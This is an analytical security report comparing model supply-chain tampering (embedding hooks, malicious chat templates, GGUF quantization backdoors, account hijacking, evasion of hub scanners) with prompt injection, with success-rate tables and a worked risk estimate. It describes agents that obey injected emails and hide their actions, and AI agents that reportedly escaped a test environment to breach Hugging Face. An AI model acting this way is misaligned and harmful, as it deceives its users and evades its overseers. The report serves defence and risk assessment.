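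A trustworthy converter can unknowingly produce a malicious model. *Mind the Gap* describes an attack, demonstrated on three popular models and nine GGUF compression types, in which a model behaves normally at full precision and maliciously after conversion to GGUF. An attacker could publish a full-precision model that passes every test and wait for a respected account to convert it. The researchers trained the weights to produce this effect rather than manipulating the embeddings, but their result still shows that an operator should test the converted file as well as the original.

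### Taking over a trusted name

An attacker who steals a publisher's password or access token can replace the files in a repository that people already use. Siddiq and colleagues include this attack in their threat model and point out that users are more willing to turn on the trust setting for a publisher with a good reputation. Hugging Face's verified badge confirms who owns an account but doesn't mean that anyone has audited the files, so it doesn't help against this attack.

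The malicious models described above came from accounts that seem to have belonged to the attackers from the start. The best recent evidence of attackers hijacking a publisher's account comes from Python packages. 24 Chasa's *Китайски хакери удариха хранилище на Microsoft чрез AI агенти* reports that someone gained access to an administrator's account in Microsoft's GitHub organisation, and that an infected version of Microsoft's agent-framework package then appeared on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. After that version was gone, the attacker uploaded another through Microsoft's official PyPI account. The package has nearly 200,000 downloads a month.

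The malicious code ran whenever Python started on a machine with the package installed, even if no program used the package. Such code could attach a hook that alters the embeddings of any model loaded afterwards. It also collected credentials for several services, including Hugging Face. If a stolen Hugging Face token allows uploads, the attacker can publish tampered models under the victim's name.

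Maintainers often discover hijacked packages quickly. According to The Next Web (2026), an infected version of PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models, was available for only 42 minutes. But even a short time can be enough to cause harm when many machines install updates automatically. A breach of another package, LiteLLM, may have exposed 500,000 credentials. Users probably wouldn't notice a tampered model as quickly, since a model with a few altered embedding rows doesn't contact strange servers or trigger a virus alert.

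An attacker may be able to take over a publisher's name without stealing the account. Hive Security lists this, called namespace hijacking, among the ways to attack model repositories. Programs usually identify a model by the names of its publisher and repository. If the publisher deletes the account and the hub lets a stranger register the same name, an old program may download whatever the stranger has uploaded. The stranger doesn't have to deceive the user, who chose the name when it still belonged to the original publisher. Hive Security is a fairly weak source, and it doesn't show how often this happens to models.

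### Breaking into the hub

A breach of Hugging Face itself could be the most powerful route, because an intruder with the right permissions could replace a developer's official files. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into part of its production systems. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the company said an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the whole attack and reached some internal databases and service credentials. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* adds that the agents came from security tests at OpenAI, had escaped from their test environment, and were searching for information on Hugging Face's servers.

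Elastic, which sells security software, describes the agents' path using a technical timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July. The agents uploaded a malicious dataset, which the hub's software processed automatically. This let them read files on one of the hub's machines and then run code there. They then collected credentials and moved to several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 of their actions.

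Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, later said at the Slush conference in Helsinki that the agents had stolen no critical data. It is unclear what he counts as critical. In its analysis of the intrusion, HiddenLayer found Hugging Face's production configuration and credentials for several services in publicly accessible repositories.

Wolf's statement is about theft, so it doesn't settle whether the agents could have altered models. Reading a database and replacing a model file require different permissions. The agents could have changed files if a credential they collected let them write to the hub's model storage or act as a publisher. The theft of credentials alone doesn't show that they could do this or that they did. They were apparently looking for information, so they had little reason to tamper with models.

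An operator who recorded a model's hash before July can check whether the model has changed since then by comparing that hash with the hash of the hub's current file. A hash displayed on the hub is weaker evidence, because an intruder who can replace a file might also be able to replace its hash.

Siddiq and colleagues describe a similar attack on local copies of a model. Companies often keep a local mirror of popular models, and most loading software caches downloads. Someone who can write to the mirror or the cache can replace a model for everyone who loads it from there, without changing the copy on Hugging Face.

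### How many models need custom code

SEP and ETTA depend on code, so the number of repositories that include custom code is one measure of an attacker's opportunity. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.74%. Nearly two thirds of the Hugging Face models with custom code generate text. The share of repositories with custom code was 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope. All 16 repositories on OpenMMLab and all 26 on PyTorch Hub had custom code.

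These figures only approximate how many models need custom code to run. The researchers counted a repository if it had a tag for custom code or contained a Python file with one of several standard names. Some of those files may not be needed to run the model. The count could also miss repositories like the fake privacy filter, whose script had a name that was not on the list.

An operator who refuses all custom code can still use more than 98% of the repositories on Hugging Face. But the rest include some important models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which the paper uses as its example of loading a model with the trust setting on. DeepSeek-R1's release in January 2025 led to a wave of new repositories with custom code.

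Siddiq and colleagues then scanned the Python files that could run while a model loads, 67,009 in total across the five hubs. The results for Hugging Face were as follows.

| Tool | What it looks for | Repositories flagged | Most common alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Insecure habits in Python code | 7.70% | A type of debugging statement (78% of alerts) |
| Semgrep | Risky patterns in code | 4.60% | Use of the NumPy library inside PyTorch code (42%) |
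| CodeQL | Flaws in how a program handles data | 5.16% | A possible timing attack on a secret (98%) |
| YARA | Signatures of malware and file types | 6.98% | A match with a 3D graphics format (83%) |

The study shows that much of this code is careless, but it doesn't provide a rate of deliberate attacks, and the 5% to 8% figure is not the share of repositories that are malicious. The debugging statements are mostly harmless, and the matches for a 3D graphics format are probably false because language models have no obvious use for one. Semgrep also found many uses of pickle, which are a real risk but also common among honest developers. The researchers describe the YARA results as short of clear evidence of malware.

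The researchers also read several hundred developer discussions about the trust setting. Many users thought the setting only let the library load descriptive data about the model, and did not realise that it runs the publisher's code. An attacker who needs the setting turned on can therefore expect some victims to do so without understanding the risk.

### What Hugging Face scans for

Hugging Face had the most extensive scanning of the five hubs when Siddiq and colleagues reviewed their documentation in October 2025. The other four had no documented malware scanning. Hugging Face scans every upload with ClamAV, which looks for known malware; PickleScan, which looks for dangerous functions in pickle files; and TruffleHog, which looks for passwords and keys included by mistake. It also uses outside scanners from Protect AI and JFrog.

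In this account, the scanning tools search files for known patterns but don't compare a model's embeddings with those in the developer's release or test how the model answers questions. A model with an edited embedding table could pass the scan, because the table is only a block of numbers and any numbers are valid.

Siddiq and colleagues ran ClamAV, PickleScan and two similar tools on the repositories they had collected and got no alerts about the code that runs when a model loads. They explain that these tools mainly examine saved model files, not the surrounding Python code. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that the code contains no hook.

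The virus scan also covers only files under 2 gigabytes, according to Hugging Face documentation cited by Cornelißen. A model with 9 billion parameters, like one of Mir2k's, takes up 2.25 gigabytes even at two bits per parameter, which is stronger compression than most people use. The scan will therefore skip it unless its publisher splits it into parts. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the five malicious GGUF files while they were online.

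Attackers have also got around the pickle scanner. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models that gave an attacker remote access to the computer of anyone who ran them. The publisher had compressed the files in an unusual format and deliberately damaged them. PickleScan stopped with an error at the damaged part, but the malicious instructions came before it and would already have run. ReversingLabs, the security company whose researchers found the models, notes a more basic weakness in the scanner, which relies on a list of dangerous functions and misses any that aren't on it. Hugging Face removed the models and improved the scanner. Screenshots of the repositories suggest the models had been online for more than eight months.

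Hugging Face has acted quickly on reports, as with the removals of November 2026, but it takes longer for someone outside the company to notice a malicious upload. The two pickle models went unnoticed for most of a year, and an attack that leaves no obvious damage could go unnoticed for longer.

### How rare malicious models are

| Campaign in 2026 | Repositories | Reported downloads | What the victim had to do |
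|---|---|---|---|
| Fake privacy filter | 1, plus 6 related ones | About 244,000 for the main one, probably inflated | Run a script on Windows |
| Credential stealer found by JFrog | 13, of which 2 targeted victims | No known victims | Load the model with the trust setting on, or with less protected software |
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,946 by 27 November | Copy a command from the model's answer and run it |
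| timdedid | 3 | 482 by 27 November | Use the model in an agent that could run commands |

In every case the victim had to do more than download a file, so the download counts are at best an upper limit on the number of victims. For the privacy filter, they aren't even a meaningful upper limit. The counts can't be added together either, because they measure different things.

Düzgün's scan comes closest to giving a rate. It found five malicious repositories among 3,273,389, or about one in 655,000. However, he looked for suspicious chat templates and for hidden data at the end of GGUF files, and many of the repositories contain neither a template nor a GGUF file. Faisal reports 226,310 GGUF repositories, and counting only those makes the rate about one in 45,000.

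The risk is higher for people who look for models without refusals. If there were about as many such models in November as the 6,500 Stokel-Walker counted in July, the rate among them was about one in 1,300, or roughly 500 times the rate for the whole hub. This comparison is rough because the two counts are four months apart and use different definitions. But the higher rate fits how the attackers worked, since they went where users already expect to download from strangers.

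All these rates cover a single day and two kinds of attack. The scan doesn't include JFrog's 13 repositories because Hugging Face had disabled them two days earlier. More malicious models must pass through the hub in a year than are present at any one time.

An operator also doesn't choose a model at random. A company that downloads Llama from Meta's own account avoids imitations and unofficial conversions, so its main remaining risks are a stolen account or a breach of the hub. None of the four campaigns in the table used either route.

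### Embedding manipulation outside the laboratory

The attackers in these cases wanted passwords, cryptocurrency and control of computers. They used ordinary malware or added instructions to the prompt, and none of the malicious models relied on altered embeddings.

This is weak evidence that nobody has tried embedding manipulation, because the people who found these models were looking for other things. Editing the embedding table changes neither the template nor the file's length, so the edited file would pass both of Düzgün's checks. Malware scanners could also miss a hook in Python code, as they missed the more elaborate code that Li and colleagues tested.

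Victims would also be less likely to report the attack. Someone who loses money from a cryptocurrency wallet will look for the cause, but a company whose chatbot answers a few requests it should have refused may never find out, or may blame the original model. Even an investigator who suspected the download might stop looking if a scanner found no malware in it.

Still, the more likely reason for the lack of cases is that attackers have little use for the technique. Stolen credentials can be sold, but a model without refusals brings its distributor no obvious income. People who want such a model can already find thousands labeled that way on Hugging Face, so there is no need to disguise one as something else. The users who downloaded the Mir2k and timdedid models were looking for what SEP and ETTA provide. To harm anyone by removing refusals, an attacker would have to reach people who want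 the refusals to work, and those people have less reason to download an unofficial copy.

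## What prompt injection requires and how often it succeeds

An attacker can attempt prompt injection whenever a model reads text from strangers, without persuading anyone to download a file. Even an operator who runs a genuine copy of the model, with the developer's own weights, tokenizer and template, is vulnerable.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the malicious text into the system, so the likely victim is the operator. For example, a customer might try to make a shop's chatbot ignore the operator's limits on refunds. In indirect injection, the attacker puts the text in an email, a web page or a file that somebody else's model later reads, so the victim can be a user who typed nothing unusual.

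*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full account of indirect prompt injection. Earlier research had generally assumed that the attacker typed the prompt. The paper showed that Bing Chat, which could read the page open in Microsoft's Edge browser, was vulnerable to instructions on that page even when the user couldn't see them. It also listed other places to plant text, such as social media posts that a search might return, code in public repositories, and emails sent to the victim. The US standards agency NIST also calls indirect prompt injection "agent hijacking".

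Some attacks fall between direct and indirect prompt injection. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in text on a website, and users who copy that text may paste the instructions into their own chat without noticing.

### What the attacker needs

An indirect prompt injection does harm only if the attacker can put text where a model will read it, the model follows the instructions in that text, and the model can cause damage through a tool or through someone who reads its output.

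*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulated case that shows all four. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The inbox contains a fake marketing email with instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In the successful attack, the assistant did both and gave the user a summary that looked normal, so a real user could have missed the deadline without learning why.

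The attacker sent an email, which anyone who knows the address can do, and the model read it while carrying out an ordinary request from the user. The damage occurred because the model could use a tool that marks messages as read and because the reader trusted its summary. Even an assistant without tools can harm a reader, for example by recommending a fraudulent website.

The attacker doesn't need to know the model's weights, change a file or run code on the victim's machine. The assistant takes the harmful action, using permissions that the user or operator gave it. Greshake and colleagues write that prompt injection requires less technical skill than earlier attacks on language models, and "almost no control over models and knowledge about them".

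Knowing more about the target does help an attacker. The attackers in the simulated case saw the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, whereas a real attacker would have to guess or find out which tools the assistant has. If the model is open-weight, an attacker can also download a copy and practise on it as often as they like without the operator seeing the failures, although the operator's instructions and the surrounding documents will differ from those used in practice.

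The chance that a planted text does harm is a product of three probabilities:

P(harm) = P(read) × P(follow, if read) × P(damage, if followed)

Most published success rates measure the second factor, sometimes combined with the third. The testers make sure that the model reads the text, which sets the first factor to 1, so a success rate is not the probability that an attacker will breach a given company. A low rate can still produce successes, because an attacker can plant text in many places at almost no cost. If 1,000 companies' assistants read the same email, a rate of 0.5% means five successes on average. The actual number could be far from five, because the attack would tend to succeed or fail together at companies that use the same model.

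### One sequence of tokens

The weakness has lasted because a model receives its instructions and its data in the same form. David C made this argument for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He points out that programmers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command.

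A language model has no such separation. The application joins the operator's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents into one sequence, and the model calculates

p(x_{n+1} | x_1, …, x_n)

which is the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. The embedding step makes no distinction either, because "forward" gets the same vector whether it comes from the operator or from a stranger's email.

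Developers train models to prioritize text that the chat template marks as the operator's. But this is only a learned behavior, and nothing else in the system enforces it.

David C concludes that developers may never eliminate prompt injection the way they can SQL injection. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that someone without privileges can trick into using its privileges for them. On this view, an operator can make attacks rarer and limit the damage, but should expect some to succeed.

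OpenAI also acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Statements since then have been more optimistic about how much training can help. In July 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet", in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. Cherny was only comparing Opus 5 with Anthropic's earlier models, so his claim doesn't contradict David C.

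Willison takes a position between the two. In June 2026, after 6,000 attempts had failed in a public challenge, he wrote that the laboratories' training appeared to make these attacks much harder. He still advised against any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

### One model, several success rates

The email case comes from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with several AI laboratories and government institutes from the UK and the US. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Participants saw each response and could adapt their attacks. The organisers asked vendors to turn off any filters around their models and switched off extended reasoning in most models. An attack usually counted as a success only if it caused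 the harmful action and left no sign of it in the answer to the user.

The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate for Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 4.8%. With enough attempts, participants succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Opus in 13.

These rates probably understate what a skilled attacker can do with a single planted text, because they average over every attempt, including those of beginners and first drafts that nobody submitted for judging. Dziemian and colleagues instead describe the rates as an upper bound, because real attackers would know less about their target.

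Two other tests of Opus 4.5 support this doubt. When the researchers selected 2,679 successful attacks from the competition and ran them on every model, Opus followed 2.5% of them. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that single attempts succeeded 4.7% of the time in a Gray Swan benchmark of attacks rated "very strong". The highest of the model's three rates is more than nine times the lowest, largely because the testers chose their attacks differently.

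The rerun also showed how well attacks transfer between models. Of the selected attacks, 30% worked on Kimi K2 and 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B, both open-weight models. The few attacks that had succeeded against Opus worked on every other model between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen worked on Opus. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of the competition's 41 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker may therefore not need to know which model the victim runs, particularly if it is one of the weaker ones.

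The measured success rate also depends on the scoring method. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection, reports an average success rate across models of 19.6% when a language model judges the results and 15.4% when a simpler automatic check does.

### What repeated attempts add

If each attempt succeeded with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

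P_k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The last column of the table shows the results of this formula for the single-attempt rates. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38.2% |
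| Claude Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's 2026 benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's 2026 benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

Repeated attempts help the attacker a great deal, but less than the formula predicts, probably because the scenarios differ in difficulty. In some, an attack succeeds early, while in others every attempt fails. Opus 4.5 withstood all 100 attempts in more than a third of cases. The tests differ too much to show progress between rows, except for the last two, where the newer model does better on the same benchmark.

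Models from other companies did worse than Opus 5 on that benchmark. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Meta's Muse Spark in 16.5% of cases and against GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable model of that generation, in 20.0%.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, which use an automated attacker, Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks, which arrive in material such as emails and files, may succeed more often because an agent has to use that material to do its work and can't simply give it less weight.

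Results also vary with the task and with the safeguards around the model. Without added safeguards, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In the graphical interface, safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of attempts in a coding environment, and in 2.09% with safeguards on. Opus 4.8 was much easier to attack in a browser before safeguards were added. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when it ran in Anthropic's own software.

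An operator who downloads a model doesn't get the safeguards that a vendor runs around its own service. Tests without added safeguards therefore reflect the operator's starting position better than that last result does.

### Open-weight models

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, contains the broadest recent comparison of open-weight models. Reflection tested its own model, Beam, and ten others as agents on modified versions of AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, AgentDyn. In every attacked run, one tool output contained a message that claimed to come from the user and asked for something harmful, such as forwarding a security code to an outside address. Each model faced 949 such runs on AgentDojo and 560 on AgentDyn. The messages all followed the same template, so the attacker couldn't adapt.

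Reflection ran everything twice, once without a defence and once with a short passage in the developer's instructions that told the agent to treat tool output as data. Seven of the models show the range:

| Model | First benchmark, no defence | First benchmark, with defence | Second benchmark, no defence | Second benchmark, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
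| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 38.6% | 11.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 45.4% | 4.6% |

An operator who replaced GPT-OSS-120B with Kimi K3 would remove nearly all of the measured risk from this message. Size doesn't explain the differences between models, because Inkling 1T, one of the larger models, did worst. A low rate doesn't always mean that a model detected the attack. Nemotron 3 Ultra, which is not in the table, had a rate of 1.2% on the first benchmark, partly because it completed few tasks of any kind.

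These rates apply to one well-known message, and an attacker who can adapt does much better. Reflection also hired Gray Swan to test Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that makes up to 200 attempts at each scenario. For indirect injection, Gray Swan used 85 recorded sessions of coding and personal assistants and counted an attack as successful if the model carried out the attacker's goal in its next turn. Individual attempts rarely worked, but across several kinds of attack, including indirect injection, Shade eventually succeeded in most scenarios. Beam may have had a slight advantage because Gray Swan had trained Shade on Claude models.

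Small models seem to be far more vulnerable. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections in synthetic versions of the compliance documents a company might ask a model to process. On average, the injections succeeded in 89.7% of cases against Qwen2.5-7B, 85.5% against Llama-3.1-8B and 83.8% against Mistral-7B, compared with 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5. Four types of injection succeeded against Sonnet at rates between 0% and 5%, so at least one other type must have worked much more often.

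Yuan and colleagues used models from the same families and of similar sizes for their embedding attack. An operator who runs one of these small models on text from strangers is therefore already seriously vulnerable to prompt injection, even if every file in the repository is genuine.

### Attacks on live systems

Well-documented cases of harm are much harder to find than success rates. David C writes that people regularly report prompt injection in systems that use generative AI, and researchers have often shown that live products are vulnerable. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) describes how four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July, and Claude for Chrome was among the targets. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes an injection that made xAI's chatbot disclose users' full chat histories. This was not a criminal attack, and Adversa AI sells AI security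 products.

Demonstrations like these show that prompt injection works on real products, but they don't show how often criminals use it or what victims lose. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents this way, which suggests that they expect to profit from it.

The attacker behind the timdedid models on Hugging Face made a real attempt at a related attack by putting a false instruction in a model file. It is unknown whether any agent followed it.

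Some successful injections probably go unnoticed, since the competition's participants showed that an agent can carry out a harmful action and then give the user a normal answer. Failed attempts may also leave little trace. In the *INFUSE* tests, no model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs, so an operator who watches only for refusals would miss almost every attempt.

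## Comparing both attacks on one deployment

Suppose an online shop runs an open-weight model that its developers downloaded from Hugging Face. The model reads customers' emails, looks up orders with a tool and sends replies without waiting for approval. Customers can also chat with it on the shop's website. The model can't run programs or change files.

A stranger might want the address on someone else's order, a written promise of a refund, or a shocking answer to post online. They could try to get any of these by emailing the shop. Most of the other methods require them to get a file onto the shop's server first.

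| Route | Access needed | What the shop must do | Knowledge of the model | Reach | Persistence | Traces left | Likely victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hook that alters embeddings | Code execution | Run the publisher's code or an altered package | Full, from a copy | Prompts that meet the attacker's condition | Until someone removes the code | Code on disk, or only in memory | The shop, and customers who get harmful answers |
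| Altered computation graph | File access | Load the graph file | Full, from a copy | Prompts with the trigger | Until someone replaces the file | Extra operations in the graph | The shop |
| Edited row of the embedding table | File access | Load the weights | Full, from a copy | Every text with that token | Until someone replaces the file; may survive fine-tuning | Different numbers in the weights | Customers whose emails contain the token |
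| Adapter with virtual tokens | File access | Load the adapter | Full, from a copy | Every prompt | Until someone removes the adapter | An extra file | The shop and its customers |
| Altered tokenizer | File access | Load the tokenizer | The vocabulary | Every text with the altered string | Until someone replaces the file; usually survives fine-tuning | A changed entry in a text file | Customers |
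| Altered chat template | File access | Use the template supplied with the model | The template's format | Conversations with the trigger | Until someone replaces the template | A few extra lines in the template | Customers, or the shop |
| Vectors sent to the server | Serving access | Open the interface to the attacker | Full, from a copy | The attacker's own requests | One request | A request with no readable text | People harmed by the answer |
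| Direct prompt injection | Text access | Offer the chat window | None, though it helps | The attacker's own conversation | One conversation | Text in the chat log | The shop |
| Indirect prompt injection | Text access | Let the model read the email | None, though it helps | Conversations that include the text | One email, or longer if the text stays in the shop's records | The email | Other customers, or the shop |

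An injected email could count as direct or indirect prompt injection. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), bases the distinction on who the system's primary user is. Here that is the shop, which set the model its task, so the email counts as indirect.

An attacker who downloads a copy of the model still can't see the shop's instructions or its order tool. In NIST's terms this is a gray-box attack, meaning the attacker has partial knowledge of the system. A dishonest publisher has the advantage of knowing exactly which model is used, because they chose it, but they usually don't know who will load it or for what.

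An injection can also spread like a computer worm. Vassilev and colleagues describe an email that tells a model to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list. The shop's model could spread an injection this way only if it can choose whom it writes to.

Fogel and colleagues compared their template backdoor with direct prompt injection on eight properties an attacker would want, such as low cost and surviving a reload of the model. The template has all eight, while direct injection lacks three, and a fourth, getting past a hub's scanners, doesn't apply to it. But the list leaves out the template's main disadvantage, which is that the victim may not load the attacker's file.

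The attacks also have different goals. NIST's taxonomy separates misuse enablement, which means getting around limits on what a model will produce, from attacks on a system's availability, integrity or privacy. SEP and ETTA enable misuse. An email that gets the shop's model to reveal another customer's address breaches privacy, even if the model still refuses every request it was trained to refuse.

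### How NIST and MITRE classify the routes

Vassilev and colleagues list four capabilities that an attacker on a generative model may have: training data control (inserting or changing training examples), query access (sending the model requests), resource control (changing documents or web pages the model will read), and model control (modifying the model's parameters). None of the routes in the table requires training data control.

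MITRE ATLAS classifies attacks by technique, so its entries match the routes more closely.

| Route | NIST capability | MITRE ATLAS entry |
|---|---|---|
| Hook that alters embeddings | Source code control, listed only for predictive AI | Modify AI Model Architecture |
| Altered computation graph | No exact match; model control is closest | Modify AI Model Architecture |
| Edited row of the embedding table | Model control | Poison AI Model |
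| Adapter with virtual tokens | Model control, loosely | Poison AI Model, loosely |
| Altered tokenizer | No exact match | Modify Prompt Construction Logic |
| Altered chat template | No exact match | Modify Prompt Construction Logic |
| Vectors sent to the server | Query access | No exact match; LLM Jailbreak is closest |
| Direct prompt injection | Query access | LLM Prompt Injection: Direct |
| Indirect prompt injection | Resource control | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect |

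NIST's four attacker capabilities for generative AI fit both kinds of injection well but fit most of the embedding routes badly. The taxonomy lists source code control, which covers changes to third-party libraries, only for predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast). A shop that planned its defences from the generative list alone would miss the access that SEP and ETTA depend on. That list also has no category for a malicious template, which arrives with the model and changes no parameters.

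ATLAS covers both. Its entry on model architecture includes operations added before or after the model's own, a description that fits a hook on the embedding layer fairly well. Its entry on prompt construction covers templates and tokenizer settings, and dates only from 31 July 2026.

ATLAS also grades how far each technique has progressed from research to real attacks. It rates all three entries used here for altered files and code as "demonstrated", one step below the top grade, "realized". The grade for prompt construction now looks out of date, since Düzgün found malicious templates on Hugging Face four months after MITRE added the entry. A related entry, for malware embedded in model files, is rated "realized".

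### How often each attack might happen

The table of routes shows what each attack takes, but not how often the shop should expect one. A rough estimate needs only two formulas:

tampered loads per year = downloads × share of downloads that are tampered

successful injections per year = emails × share that are malicious × share of those the model obeys

| Number | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model downloads a year | 20 | Assumed |
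| Share of downloads that are tampered | 5 in 3,273,389, or 5 in 226,310 | Assumed equal to the rate in Düzgün's scan, over all repositories or only those with GGUF files |
| Emails a year | 100,000 | Assumed |
| Share of emails that are malicious | 1 in 100,000 | Assumed |
| Share of malicious emails the model obeys | 1% to 10% | Assumed, with published tests as a loose guide |

For tampered models, this gives

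20 × 5 / 3,273,389 ≈ 0.00003 loads a year

20 × 5 / 226,310 ≈ 0.0004 loads a year

and for injection

100,000 × 1/100,000 × (0.01 to 0.1) = 0.01 to 0.1 successes a year

At the higher estimated rate of tampering, the shop would load a tampered model about once in 2,300 years. Its model would follow instructions in a malicious email once in 10 to 100 years. Prompt injection would be between 23 and about 3,300 times as frequent as tampering, depending on where each rate falls in its range.

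Tampering would be as frequent as prompt injection if between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200 downloads were tampered with and the tampering took effect. At that rate, 20 downloads would lead to an average of 0.01 to 0.1 successful attacks. The GGUF rate is 1 in 45,000, so it would have to be at least 23 times higher to reach this range.

Other counts give very different rates. ThreatRoundup reports that Düzgün's scan examined 572,184 chat templates, which is arguably a better denominator because the search relied partly on templates. *Canary*, an unsigned project page, claims to have found 24 malicious templates in 185,000 GGUF models, with no false positives. Protect AI, one of the companies that scan models for Hugging Face, examined more than four million models and found unsafe or suspicious issues in about 51,700, according to The Next Web.

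| Basis for the rate | Share of models | Expected number in 20 downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Düzgün's five, over all repositories | 1 in 655,000 | 0.00003 |
| Düzgün's five, over templates examined | 1 in 114,000 | 0.0002 |
| Düzgün's five, over GGUF repositories | 1 in 45,000 | 0.0004 |
| *Canary*'s claim | 1 in 7,700 | 0.003 |
| Needed to match injection | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Protect AI's "unsafe or suspicious" models | About 1 in 77 | 0.26 |

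Only Protect AI's figure is above the break-even range, and it counts suspicious models as well as malicious ones. For tampering to match injection, between 4% and 39% of the flagged models would have to be malicious and work against the shop. That seems unlikely because scanners flag many harmless practices, but the comparison depends heavily on what a scanner counts.

The least certain number in the injection estimate is the share of emails that are malicious, which tests of injection don't measure. That number could be far too high without changing which attack has the higher rate. Even if the model obeyed only 1% of malicious emails, the injection rate would exceed the GGUF rate as long as the shop received at least one such email every 23 years.

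The expected number of successful injections also depends on the model. Some small models obeyed injected instructions in almost 90% of tests. With such a model, the shop could expect 0.9 successful injections a year, and tampering would match that only if 1 in 22 downloads contained tampering that took effect. Kimi K3 obeyed a standard injected message in at most 0.2% of runs. At that rate, the expected number falls to 0.002 a year, which is still more than four times the GGUF figure for tampering.

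### What the estimate omits

Düzgün's scan did not check for altered embeddings, so how often the shop would load a model that has them is unknown. Neither 0.00003 nor 0.0004 is an estimate of that rate.

The five models would also have done little to this shop. The timdedid templates told an agent to run a script, and the shop's model has no tool for that. The Mir2k templates made the model print a command that looks for the trojan inside a model file on the same computer. A customer who received the command by email and ran it would normally have no such file. The estimate counts every load of a tampered model but only the injections that succeeded, so it overstates how frequent tampering is compared with injection.

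Some other omissions understate the risk. The scan covers one day, and a repository can change afterwards. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull*, part of a companion catalogue to ATLAS, describes publishers who release something legitimate, gain users and then push a malicious update. If the shop's server fetches the newest version whenever it restarts, 20 downloads a year could become hundreds, each a chance to receive a malicious version. Even an unchanged repository can become more dangerous. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the script in the fake privacy filter got its next command from a public web page, so the attacker could change the malware without editing the repository.

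The estimate also assumes that the shop chooses repositories at random. If its developers try whatever is new or trending, the risk is higher than estimated. ThreatRoundup reports that the Mir2k account also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected to be released soon.

An attacker may also target this shop deliberately, which would make the background rates almost irrelevant. They could keep sending emails. If each email had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 emails would give a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63), though in practice repeated attempts tend to add less than this. To target the shop with a tampered model, they would have to learn which model it plans to use and get it to choose their copy. An employee or contractor who can write to the shop's model folder could skip both steps, and a scan of Hugging Face does not measure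 that risk.

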